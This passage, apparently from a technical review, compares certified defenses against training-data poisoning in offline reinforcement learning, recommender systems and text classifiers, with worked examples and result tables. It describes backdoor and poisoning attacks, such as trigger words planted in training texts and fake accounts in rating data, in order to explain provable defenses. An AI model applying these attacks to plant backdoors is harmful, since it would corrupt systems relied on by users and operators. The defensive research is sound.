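| Game | Method | Score | Mean radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | PARL | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Noisy training | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | PARL | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
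| Breakout | Noisy training | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The gain is large in Freeway, where a radius of 58.7 is 6% of the dataset's 976 trajectories. In Breakout, the largest radius quadrupled but the mean radius rose by only 15%, so most of the benefit went to states where the policies already agreed. More noise raised the mean radius in Breakout to 16.9, but the score fell to 268.4. Liu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as one change, whereas COPA counts it as two, so the difference between them is wider for replacements than it appears in the table.

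PARL's results differ considerably between the two papers. Its mean radius for Breakout with DQN rose from 2.1 in the original experiments to 6.6 in the rerun, while for Freeway it fell from 16.8 to 10.1. Radii depend heavily on the dataset and the training set-up, so comparisons between papers are not very informative.

The papers also disagree about which states are well protected. Liu and colleagues say that the states with large radii, where one action is clearly best, are typically the critical moments. Wu and colleagues say that critical moments are when base policies are most likely to disagree. Both papers report radii over all the steps of an episode, so these results can't show which view is right. The Breakout example supports Wu and colleagues, but every policy may brake when a car is about to hit a wall.

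Noisy training can also certify against an attacker who edits single steps across many trajectories. In Freeway, with the same noise as in the table, the mean certified radius was 145.5 edited steps out of two million. COPA counts an episode with one edited step as a replaced trajectory, so an attacker who edits one step in each of many episodes soon exceeds the number of replaced trajectories that COPA can certify against.

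### Steering angles and robot arms

All of these per-action certificates need a finite list of actions. A steering angle can take any value, and 50 base policies would seldom choose exactly the same one. For continuous control, Liu and colleagues certify only the expected total reward.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, certify a numeric prediction by training a model on each shard and outputting the median of the models' predictions. Suppose 11 base policies propose these steering angles, in degrees: −2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 12. The median is 4. An attacker who controls two of the policies can change their proposals to any value, but the median can move at most two places along the list, so it stays between 3 and 5. If the attacker controls three, it stays between 2 and 6. In general, if T models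 vote (T being odd) and n of them predict a value at or below some limit, the median stays at or below that limit as long as no more than n − (T + 1)/2 of the models change their predictions.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on ordinary prediction tasks, where they could guarantee the accuracy of up to half the test predictions with 1% of the training data corrupted. In a policy, the certificates for separate steps don't combine as they do with fixed actions, because an angle that may lie between 3 and 5 degrees leads to a range of next states and the defender has counted votes in only one of them. A certificate for the whole drive would have to cover that whole range of states, which widens with every step.

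Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use a single model instead of voting. They keep an upper and a lower bound on each of its parameters throughout training, and widen the bounds at every update to allow for anything the attacker could have done to the data. The finished model therefore lies within the bounds, and its predictions lie within a range that can be calculated. One test bounds the steering angles that a driving model predicts when an attacker can alter a limited number of labels. This is close to a certificate for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's demonstrations and needs no rewards, but it again covers one prediction at a time.

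The PARL proof doesn't use rewards either, so it holds for imitation learning whenever the actions come from a finite list. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found imitation-learning policies highly vulnerable, even to attacks that leave the expert's recorded actions correct. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) plants backdoors in models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions by poisoning only 1% of the training data. Some of these models, such as OpenVLA, choose from discrete actions, while others produce continuous movements.

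Recent defenses for these robot models rely on testing. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors a model's internal uncertainty for signs of a visual trigger while the model runs. This made the tested attacks less successful without retraining the model or reducing its ordinary performance, but there is no proof that it works against other attacks.

Certifying an action by vote against 1% poisoning would require very small shards. If the attacker has added 1% of the demonstrations, even a unanimous vote needs more than twice as many shards as poisoned demonstrations. Each shard would then hold fewer than 50 demonstrations, however large the dataset. By comparison, the Freeway shards in Wu and colleagues' experiments held about 2,400 trajectories each.

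## Can a minimum total reward be guaranteed after poisoning?

An agent can often take different actions and earn the same total reward. In Breakout, for example, the paddle can drift while the ball is flying away without affecting the score. If poisoning could cause even one such harmless change, it is impossible to prove that the agent's actions will stay the same, but it may still be possible to guarantee a minimum total reward.

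Wu and colleagues define this guarantee as a lower bound J_K on total reward, where K is the poisoning budget. Every policy trained on data within K changes of the original earns at least J_K.

### Searching the routes an attacker could cause

COPA first computes which actions the attacker could force in a given state. An exact rule determines these actions under PARL, which counts votes in the current state only. Suppose 20 base policies cast 10 votes for action A, 9 for B and 1 for C, ties go to the earlier letter, and the attacker can corrupt five policies. Moving one vote from A to B is enough to make B win. C can reach at most six votes, so it can win only if A and B both fall to five. That would take nine changes, five from A and four from B. The attacker therefore cannot force C, even though five changes would be enough if C only had to beat A.

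In general, the attacker can force action a if

Σ max(0, n_x − n_a − K + t_x) ≤ K,

where the sum runs over all other actions x, n_x is the number of votes for x, and t_x is 1 if x beats a in a tie and 0 otherwise. Each term is the number of votes that x must lose for a to win.

The search follows every possible action from the first state to the end of the episode, with a new vote at each state, and the floor is the lowest total reward on any route. Suppose the delivery cart, with its 11 base policies, has a new three-step route and two actions at each step:

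| Situation | Votes | Certified radius | Points for the winning action | Points for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 9 to 2 | 3 | 2 | not explored |
| Step 2 | 7 to 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Step 3, usual route | 10 to 1 | 4 | 5 | not explored |
| Step 3, after a wrong turn at step 2 | 8 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

With K = 2, the attacker can change only the action at step 2. The search follows two routes instead of eight, one worth 2 + 3 + 5 = 10 points and the other 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, so the guaranteed minimum is 7. With K = 3, the attacker can also change the last action on the 7-point route, which lowers the minimum to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. With K = 4, the attacker can change the first action too, and the search has to explore everything that might follow.

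Wu and colleagues' algorithm raises the budget in the same way. At each state, it records the smallest budget that would make another action possible. It then moves to the lowest of these budgets and adds the new branches. If rewards are never negative, it abandons any route whose reward so far is at least the total reward of the worst complete route.

### How exact is the floor?

Wu and colleagues proved that the rule for PARL is tight for a single state, meaning that for each action on the list, some attack within the budget can force it. But the search allows the attacker to corrupt a different group of K base policies at each state, while a real attack corrupts one group for the whole episode. In the three-shard table used earlier to explain collective certificates, an attacker with one change could alter any two of the three outputs but never all three. If those votes occurred at three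 successive states, the search would still include the route on which all three actions change. The floor is valid, but it can be lower than the total reward under any real attack.

Even the list of possible actions is hard to compute under TPARL, which adds up votes over the last W states. Under PARL, a base policy has one vote, so corrupting it takes a vote from only one rival action. Under TPARL it has W votes, which may be spread over several rivals. To make a chosen action win, the attacker must find a small group of base policies that together take enough votes from every rival. This contains the set cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Wu and colleagues used this to prove that finding the exact list of possible actions is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

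They therefore test each rival action separately, as if the attacker could choose the best K policies against that action alone. The resulting list contains every action the attacker can force and perhaps some it can't, so the guaranteed minimum may again be too low. For DPARL, which chooses its own window length, they also compute a list that may be too long. It is an open question whether the exact list can be computed efficiently.

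### Short games and exact replays

The number of states to search may grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state, so Wu and colleagues limited the search to 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway. In these runs, PARL with 50 DQN base policies and no poisoning earned 4, 2 and 28.31 points. Similar policies earned about 11 points in Freeway and 60 in Breakout over 1,000 steps, so the guaranteed minimum rewards cover only a small part of a normal game.

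Freeway tolerated the most poisoning, as it had for single actions. Using 50 shards gave higher guaranteed minimum rewards than using 30, and QR-DQN and C51 almost always had higher guaranteed minimums than DQN. Pooling votes over time helped only in Freeway. DPARL sometimes did worse than TPARL, perhaps because an attacker can influence its choice of window, or because its list of possible actions is less exact.

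COPA's search also needs a finite list of actions, a fixed starting state and an environment that always responds to an action in the same way. Wu and colleagues suggest handling randomness by repeating each action many times and following all the likely outcomes, which would give a probabilistic lower bound on the total reward. The defender would still need a simulator that can try any action from any state, which hospitals and roads don't provide.

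### Hiding each trajectory in noise

Liu and colleagues' Multi-Level Certified Defense guarantees a minimum total reward without a search, using the same noisy training that certifies single actions. The noise follows the rules of differential privacy, a technique developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset. If one record hardly affects the probability of any result, nobody can use the result to learn much about the person in that record, and a poisoned record can't do much damage.

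Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. It satisfies the definition for r changes if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by at most r items and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits the factor by which a probability can differ, to about 1.65 for ε = 0.5. The number δ is a small allowance for rare results that exceed this limit.

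To protect whole trajectories, training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of trajectories.
2. Work out how each one would change the model's parameters, and shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit.
3. Average the changes and add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Apply the result to the model.

The limit keeps a poisoned trajectory from changing the model much in any one update, and the noise hides most of the change that remains. More noise lowers ε, while more updates or more poisoned items raise it. When δ is zero, ε for r poisoned items is at most r times its value for one.

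The lower bound on reward follows from the definition. Suppose the total reward X always lies between 0 and b, and let J be its average over the randomness in both training and play.

- The average of such a quantity is J = ∫₀ᵇ Pr[X > t] dt.
- Playing a game with a finished policy uses no further training data, so the definition also limits the probability that X exceeds t. For every t, Pr[X > t] after clean training is at most e^ε times its value after poisoned training, plus δ.
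- Integrating both sides from 0 to b gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned) + bδ.
- Rearranging gives J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · (J(clean) − bδ).

If J(clean) = 100, b = 200, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, then bδ is 0.002 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.6065 × 99.998, or about 60.65. Nearly all the loss comes from ε. Raising ε to 1 lowers the minimum to about 36.8, and guaranteeing half of the clean reward requires an ε of at most about 0.69.

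The proof does not refer to individual actions or states, so it works for continuous movements and random environments. Liu and colleagues mostly use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which gives a tighter bound on how much the effect of poison builds up over many updates. For single actions in Freeway, at the same noise level, the mean certified radius was 58.7 trajectories with this variant and 0.7 with the standard definition above.

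### Estimating the clean reward

The defender has to estimate J(clean) by playing. Liu and colleagues played ten games with each of their 50 policies, then used a standard inequality for 500 random draws to get a lower bound on J(clean) that holds with 99.9% confidence. The margin for sampling error can reach 8.7% of b. If the 100 in the example were a measured average, the provable clean reward could be as low as 82.6, which would reduce the floor from 60.65 to about 50.

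That inequality assumes independent draws, but ten games played by one policy share the randomness of its training. If a policy scored nearly the same in every game, the sample would be little more informative than 50 independent draws, and the margin could reach 28% of b. The estimate also requires hundreds of games in the real environment or a good simulator, so this method is also hard to use where trial runs are dangerous.

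If the data may already be poisoned, the developer can measure the reward of the policy they trained. The proof is then useful for problems that ordinary games don't reveal, such as a backdoor. Suppose the trigger has no effect on policies trained on clean data, and the bound holds for this amount of poison with ε = 0.5. If the poisoned policies average a reward of 100 without the trigger, policies trained on clean data would average at least 60.65, with or without the trigger. Applying the bound again shows that the poisoned policies average at least 36.8 when the trigger appears.

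### Floors and real attacks on a running robot

Liu and colleagues tested their method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous movements, which COPA can't certify. They used 2,000 trajectories and the learning algorithm IQL. At the middle of three noise levels, the average reward without poisoning was 87.0. They then poisoned the rewards in some trajectories, either replacing them with random numbers or reversing their sign.

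| Poisoned trajectories | Certified floor | Average after random rewards | Average after reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The policies earned much more reward than the guaranteed minimum. But both attacks changed only the rewards, while the certificate also covers attackers who change states and actions. A stronger attack might bring the policies closer to the minimum, so the gap doesn't show how much higher the guarantee could be.

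### Is 7% really 900 times better than 0.008%?

Liu and colleagues' main result is that performance drops by no more than half when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned. They compare this 7% with 0.008% for COPA. Both figures are shares of trajectories for Freeway, but the two datasets differ greatly in size.

| Game | Method | Trajectories in the dataset | Share that can be poisoned | Number (about) |
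|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | 10 |
| Freeway | Noisy training | 976 | 7.17% | 70 |
| Breakout | COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | 16 |
| Breakout | Noisy training | 3,648 | 2.05% | 75 |

Measured in trajectories, the advantage is about sevenfold in Freeway and fivefold in Breakout. COPA's budget depends on the number of shards and how well the base policies agree, so the same budget is a smaller percentage of a larger dataset. On Liu and colleagues' smaller dataset, PARL's mean radius of 10.1 for single actions was 1% of the data. However, replacing a trajectory counts as two changes under COPA, so against an attacker who replaces trajectories, the comparison in Freeway is 70 to COPA's 5.

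The guaranteed minimum rewards also cover different lengths of play. COPA's apply only to the first 400 steps of Freeway and the first 75 of Breakout, while Liu and colleagues certify full games, which they say normally last 2,000 and 600 steps. The clean reward over 75 steps of Breakout is two points, so a drop of half is a single point. Certifying full games is an advance that the percentages don't reflect.

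A budget of 70 trajectories is useful in practice. According to *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, poisoning 1% of a dataset can reduce an agent's performance by 90%, and 1% of the Freeway data is about ten trajectories.

### Trajectories or single steps

What "7% of the data" means also depends on what counts as an item. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker interferes while the data are being collected. One altered step can change everything that follows in that episode, so they count whole trajectories. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the finished log. Editing one step there leaves the later steps unchanged, so they count transitions, which are single steps consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

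For the same minimum total reward, the certificate covered about ten times as many poisoned transitions as poisoned trajectories. In Freeway, that would be roughly 700 of two million transitions, or 0.035%. The number is small because the certificate must hold even if an attacker picks the most damaging transitions in the whole dataset.

Each certificate covers attacks that the other does not. An attacker who rewrites 50 Freeway trajectories from start to finish changes about 100,000 transitions, and only the trajectory certificate covers that many. If the attacker instead edits a single step in each of 500 trajectories, only the transition certificate applies. The defender has to choose before training because the two certificates require different ways of adding noise. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a training method that supports both.

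### What the noise costs

Noise also lowers the reward when nobody attacks. The noise levels differ between games, and these are the average scores on clean data:

| Game and algorithm | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | PARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 320.8 | 268.4 | 325.7 |
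| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 270.4 | 102.7 | 330.1 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 87.0 | 83.4 | cannot be used |

A guarantee of half the clean reward is therefore weaker than it seems if "clean" refers to the noisy policy. In Freeway, half of DQN's score at high noise is 8.0, which is 40% of its score without noise. In Breakout, the figure is 35%. PARL's scores are also well below those of noise-free training, so COPA has a similar drawback.

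COPA's floor is certain for one particular policy, as long as the environment behaves exactly as it did in the search. Liu and colleagues' floor applies to the average over many training runs, and it relies on an estimate that has a small chance of being wrong. If the highest possible total is 200, the average could be 60 even if 70% of training runs produced a policy that earns nothing. A hospital that trains and deploys a single policy would need a guarantee for that policy, which the average doesn't provide.

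### Bounds on the gap to the best policy

Other theoretical work bounds how far a policy learned from corrupted data falls short of the best possible one. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) scales rewards so that an episode earns at most 1. It proves that, in environments with a certain linear structure, corruption increases this shortfall by at most a constant times ζd/n, where ζ is the total amount of corruption, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and n is the number of episodes.

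The proof doesn't give the constant. With ζ = 10, d = 100 and n = 1,000, the extra gap is at most 1 times the constant. A constant of 0.1 would make this a useful bound, but a constant of 1 would guarantee nothing, since no policy can lose more than the whole reward. The defender also has to know ζ, which measures how far the attacker distorted rewards and transitions, but can't determine it from the log.

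These results are more useful for showing what makes poisoning harder to resist. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, in the worst case, the gap must grow with the number of features. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the bound depends heavily on how well the data cover the situations that matter. With uniform coverage, the bound shrinks almost in proportion to the share of corrupted data. Under two weaker conditions, it shrinks only with the square root or the fourth root of that share. For 1% corruption, these factors are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, which the bound also multiplies by powers of the episode length and another unknown constant.

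## How many recommendations can be proved to survive fake users?

Shops and streaming services recommend items by comparing what different people liked. They keep a rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell stays empty until the user rates that item. A recommender system learns from the whole table and shows each user a top-N list, the N unrated items it predicts the user will like most.

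Anyone who can open an account can add a row to the table. Jia and colleagues give a small example in which the system recommends one film to each user:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 | Recommended before | Recommended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | | | Film 5 | Film 4 |
| User 2 | 4 | | 5 | | | Film 5 | Film 5 |
| User 3 | | | 5 | 1 | 4 | Film 1 | Film 2 |
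| User 4 | 4 | 2 | | | 4 | Film 3 | Film 3 |
| Fake user | | 4 | 5 | 4 | | | |

Three ratings from one fake user change the recommendation for two of the four real users.

### Counting users instead of ratings

Opening and maintaining accounts costs the attacker money, but each account can then rate as many items as the attacker likes. The certificate in PORE therefore covers attacks by up to e fake users, with no limit on their ratings. In MovieLens-100k, a standard dataset in which 943 people gave about 100,000 ratings to 1,682 films, one fake user who rated every film would add 1.7% to the total. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows every genuine rating and how the system works. It doesn't cover hijacked accounts, because it assumes that genuine users' ratings stay the same.

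To use PORE, the defender picks a set of items to protect for a given user. The system is (e, r)-provably robust for that user if at least r of the protected items appear in the user's recommendations, no matter what ratings up to e fake users give. If the protected set is the user's original top-N list, r is the minimum overlap between the lists before and after the attack. If it is a set of films the user is known to like, r is the minimum number of those films that will be recommended.

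### Voting by random groups of users

PORE trains each base recommender on the complete rows of a group of s randomly chosen users. Each recommender suggests a fixed number of items, N′, to every user in its group and nothing to anyone else. An item's probability for a given user is the share of all possible groups whose recommender would suggest it to that user. The ensemble recommends to each user the N items with the highest probabilities.

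Separate shards would work badly here because each user's ratings would be in only one shard, so only one base recommender could vote on that user's list. Random groups overlap, so many recommenders are trained on each user's ratings. But with groups of 200 out of 943 users, any one user is in only 21.2% of the groups, so no item's probability can exceed 0.212, even if every recommender trained on that user's ratings suggests it.

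### How far one fake user can shift the votes

Suppose one fake user joins the 943 genuine ones, and take the list of a genuine user called Ana.

- A random group of 200 leaves out the fake user with probability 744/944, or 0.788. These groups were all possible before the attack, and their recommenders make the same suggestions as before.
- A group includes both Ana and the fake user with probability (200 × 199)/(944 × 943), or about 0.045. The attacker can change Ana's list only through these groups.

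In the worst case, every recommender trained on a group with both users drops a protected film and suggests a rival instead. If the two films' original probabilities were p and q, the protected film's probability is now at least 0.788p and the rival's is at most 0.788q + 0.045. The protected film therefore stays ahead if 0.788p is greater than 0.788q + 0.045, that is, if p is greater than q + 0.057.

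The theorem gives this shift for any number of fake users as

σ = (s/n′) · C(n′, s)/C(n, s) − s/n,

where n is the number of genuine users, n′ = n + e, and C(n, s) is the number of different groups of s users that can be drawn from n. With n = 943, s = 200 and e = 1, this is 0.269 − 0.212, or about 0.057. The protected film therefore needs a lead of about 27% of the recommenders that know Ana.

### Rivals have to share the fake votes

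An attacker who wants fewer than r protected items on the list must get at least N − r + 1 other items onto it. If each base recommender suggests only one item, a vote for one rival is a vote that the others don't get. Suppose the list has three films, and the probabilities before the fake user joins are:

| Film | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

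The list is A, B and C. The attacker can replace C with D by raising D by 0.01. To remove B as well, the attacker must raise both D and E to 0.05, which takes 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. One fake user can add only 0.057 in total, so at least two of the three films survive. Checking each rival separately would prove only that A survives, because 0.057 is enough to lift either D or E above B.

The weakest of c rivals can't end up above their average, which is at most (P + N′σ)/c, where P is the sum of their original probabilities. PORE calculates this limit for each possible c, along with the limit for a single rival, and uses the lowest. It then searches for the largest r at which the r-th strongest protected item is still above the limit.

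The shift grows quickly as fake users join, because fewer groups are free of them. The table gives the values for MovieLens-100k with groups of 200, lists of ten and one suggestion per recommender. The last column assumes the most favourable case, in which the rivals start with no votes.

| Fake users | σ | Probability a film must exceed for PORE to guarantee one film |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.006 |
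| 3 | 0.219 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 2.029 | 0.203 |
| 11 | 2.620 | 0.262 |

Since no film can have a probability above 0.212, PORE can't guarantee anything against more than ten fake users (just over 1% of the number of genuine users) with these settings. Groups of 100 would raise the limit to 21 fake users, but each recommender would learn from half as many people.

### Sampling instead of training every recommender

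There are about 10^210 possible groups of 200 users, so Jia and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a random sample, as in bagging. They trained 100,000 recommenders and counted how many suggested each film. They then used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn such a count into a range for the true probability. A film suggested by 5,000 of the recommenders gets a range of about 0.046 to 0.054. The certificate uses the bottom of the range for protected films and the top for rivals.

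These ranges are wide for such a large sample because they must all be right at once. Jia and colleagues allowed a total chance of 0.001 that any user's r is wrong. Dividing that among 943 users and 1,682 films leaves less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error for each range. Training fewer recommenders hardly affects the recommendations, but it widens the ranges and so lowers the number of films PORE can guarantee.

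### Results on film ratings

Jia and colleagues hid a quarter of each user's ratings and checked whether the system recommended the hidden films. Precision is the share of recommended films that were hidden, recall is the share of hidden films that the system recommended, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The researchers used two base algorithms, IR, which recommends films similar to those a user has rated, and BPR, which learns to rank films for each user. The table shows the results without an attack for lists of ten recommendations. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users and about a million ratings.

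| Dataset | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | Single IR | 0.331 | 0.176 | 0.194 |
| MovieLens-100k | PORE with IR | 0.333 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
| MovieLens-100k | Single BPR | 0.350 | 0.182 | 0.199 |
| MovieLens-100k | PORE with BPR | 0.352 | 0.173 | 0.193 |
| MovieLens-1M | Single IR | 0.270 | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| MovieLens-1M | PORE with IR | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.126 |
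| MovieLens-1M | Single BPR | 0.324 | 0.118 | 0.145 |
| MovieLens-1M | PORE with BPR | 0.363 | 0.119 | 0.152 |

Voting costs little accuracy here, and it improves BPR's precision on the larger dataset. The main cost is training 100,000 recommenders.

Certified precision, recall and F1 are lower bounds on these scores under any attack within the budget. To compute them, the defender replaces the actual number of hits with r, the number of the user's hidden films that are guaranteed to stay in the recommendations. If a user has 20 hidden films and gets 10 recommendations, and r is 2, certified precision is 2/10, recall is 2/20 and F1 is 4/30, or about 0.13.

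The certified scores fall quickly. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, reran PORE on MovieLens-100k and compared it with a method of their own that assumes a weaker attacker:

| Fake users | PORE, certified precision | PORE, certified recall | Lai and colleagues, certified precision | Lai and colleagues, certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.170 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
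| 3 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Only 15% of the ratings were hidden, which leaves fewer films to find and probably explains the lower precision without an attack. With three fake users, PORE guarantees an average of 0.56 hidden films in a list of ten, down from about two. With ten fake users, the average is 0.15, so at least 85% of users are not guaranteed any hidden films. PORE certifies each user separately, so one set of fake accounts may be unable to do this much damage to every user at once.

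Certified F1 follows a similar pattern in Jia and colleagues' experiments. As in bagging, larger groups raised the scores when there were few fake users but made them fall faster as more fake users joined. Having each base recommender suggest more films had the same effect.

### Why ordinary bagging certifies nothing here

Jia and colleagues also adapted the older certificate for bagging, treating each film as a class and each user as a test input. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, a single fake user reduced the adapted certificate's scores to zero. They attribute PORE's advantage to considering several competing items together.

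A second reason is that Jia and colleagues' 2020 proof for bagging counts every group that contains a fake user, including groups that don't include Ana and so never vote on her list. To survive one added user, a film needs a lead of more than (1 + 1/n)^s − 1, which is 0.236 for n = 943 users and groups of s = 200. That is higher than the maximum possible probability of 0.212. Changing the group size doesn't help, because (1 + 1/n)^s − 1 is never smaller than s/n, the largest share of groups that can include Ana.

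### Limiting what each fake user can rate

Jia and colleagues suggested that a limit on how many items each fake user can rate would allow stronger guarantees, and Lai and colleagues' method uses such a limit. It randomly deletes some users and then some of the remaining ratings before training each base recommender. A fake user cannot affect that recommender if the deletions remove the account or all its ratings.

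Suppose the method deletes each user with probability 0.8 and each rating with probability 0.8, and fake users rate at most ten films. The chance that one fake user has no ratings left is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8^10, or about 0.82. The chance that three fake users all have no ratings left is 0.55, compared with 0.51 if the method deletes only whole users. If fake users could rate at most five films, the chance for all three would be 0.65.

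In the table above, the limit was ten ratings per fake user. Genuine users in MovieLens-100k rated 106 films on average, so a fake user with an ordinary number of ratings would exceed that limit. The platform could enforce it only by also discarding most of the genuine ratings. PORE's scores are lower, but they hold no matter how many ratings each fake user submits.

### Promoting a single film

PORE offers less protection against sellers who promote a single item. *Spattack* (2025) describes such promotion as typically stealthier and more harmful than attacks that make recommendations worse overall. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) measures success by whether the chosen item enters genuine users' top-K lists. Its fake accounts resemble real ones, and the attacker uses the recommendations those accounts receive to improve them.

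To prove that fake users can't push a new item into a user's top ten, PORE would have to prove that all ten original items stay in the list. With groups of 200 users and one suggestion per recommender, it can't do this on MovieLens-100k even for one fake user. The ten films have a total probability of at most 0.212, so the least likely has at most 0.021, while a film outside the list can gain 0.057. PORE can guarantee eight of the ten at best. If each recommender suggested ten films, all ten could have probabilities near 0.212 and the full list could withstand one or two fake users, but only if the recommenders agreed almost completely.

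The guarantee also doesn't cover the order of the list, so a promoted film could take first place while the surviving films move down. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work, for which they propose proving an upper limit on the number of genuine users who would see the promoted item.

### When the ratings may already be poisoned

Jia and colleagues' procedure requires a clean rating matrix, which an open platform may not have. The theorem holds for any starting matrix, but it covers only fake users who join later. Suppose a platform's data already contain three fake users, and PORE certifies r = 2 for a budget of five. At least two protected films will then be recommended even if five more fake users join. If the protected set is the current recommendation list, the first three fake users may have put those two films there. If the protected set consists of films the user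 is known to like, the guarantee is still useful.

PORE's proof covers adding users but not removing them, so the certificate doesn't show what a system trained without the fake users already in the data would have recommended. Deep Partition Aggregation and the bagging certificate cover both. However, PORE's counting argument also applies to removing users. Suppose at most one of the 943 existing users is fake. Groups that include both that user and Ana are about 4.5% of the total, so the fake user can have added at most 0.045 to any film's probability. If a film leads a rival by more than that, it would also lead in a system trained without the fake user. The platform still has to assume a maximum number of existing fake accounts, which it can't check from the ratings.

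Genuine new users also count toward the budget, because the guarantee depends on how many users are added, whether real or fake. A certificate with a budget of five therefore no longer holds once a sixth new user joins. A growing platform would have to retrain its base recommenders and recompute the guarantees regularly.

### Recommenders built on language models

No one appears to have published a poisoning certificate for a recommender built on a language model. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies, finds that most work on making these systems robust is empirical, and lists provable robustness as a direction for future research. The closest recent certificate is in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025). It holds with certainty and covers added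 nodes with any number of connections, which are much like fake users with unlimited ratings. But it protects the labels that a model gives to nodes or whole graphs rather than recommendation lists.

Existing defenses look for signs of manipulation. Wang and colleagues describe one that uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fraudulent and gives suspicious users less weight in training. *GuardAgent* (2026) looks for manipulated item descriptions and updates its rules as attacks change. Neither comes with a proof, and *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) concludes that existing defenses have limited effect against data poisoning.

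PORE would be hard to transfer to these systems. Fine-tuning 100,000 language models would take far more compute than training 100,000 simple recommenders. A guarantee against a limited number of fake users also doesn't cover attacks through text. Wang and colleagues describe backdoors in which the attacker puts a trigger into item descriptions in the training data, and the model then recommends any item that carries the trigger, whatever the user's tastes. If thousands of genuine users have bought an item with a poisoned description, nearly every random group of users will include some of them, so nearly every base recommender will train on the poisoned text.

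## How can text classifiers be certified when many training examples are poisoned?

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Base models can vote on these classes as they do for images, so Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) works on text without changes. The difficulty is the large number of poisoned examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker typically inserts a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", into many training texts that carry the label the attacker wants. Experiments often poison 10% or 20% of the training set.

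HSOL, a dataset for detecting offensive language, has 5,823 training texts. If an attacker poisoned 10% of them, certifying even a unanimous vote would require at least 1,165 shards. Each shard would have only about five texts, which is far too few to learn from.

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, measured how many poisoned texts an attacker needs. They used 60,614 training texts from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. When the attacker could also change labels, fewer than 300 poisoned texts made the trigger work every time. A clean-label attack, which leaves every label correct and is therefore harder to notice, needed almost 3,000. They cut that number to about a fifth by first rewording the texts so that an ordinary classifier misjudged them.

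### Splitting the words instead of the texts

A backdoor may appear in thousands of texts, but its trigger often consists of only a few words. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, therefore divide the vocabulary among the base models instead of the examples:

1. Hash every word and use the result to assign it to one of m groups. A given word belongs to the same group in every text.
2. Split each training text into m sub-texts, one per group, and give each the label of the original. Sort the words in each sub-text into a fixed order, such as their order in the language model's vocabulary.
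3. Train one base classifier on each group's sub-texts, with a fixed random seed.
4. Split a new text in the same way, show each classifier its own sub-text and take a majority vote. In a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

In one example, Pei and colleagues split "good and cf solid storytelling" into three groups: "cf storytelling", "solid" and "and good". The word "cf" always goes to the first group, so even if it appears in half of the training texts, the classifiers for the other two groups never receive it in training or in use.

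Sorting the words protects against attacks that use sentence structure as the trigger. For example, an attacker might turn "the film is full of charm" into "When it comes to this film, it is full of charm". Sorting removes the original word order from the classifiers' input, so only the added words can help the attacker.

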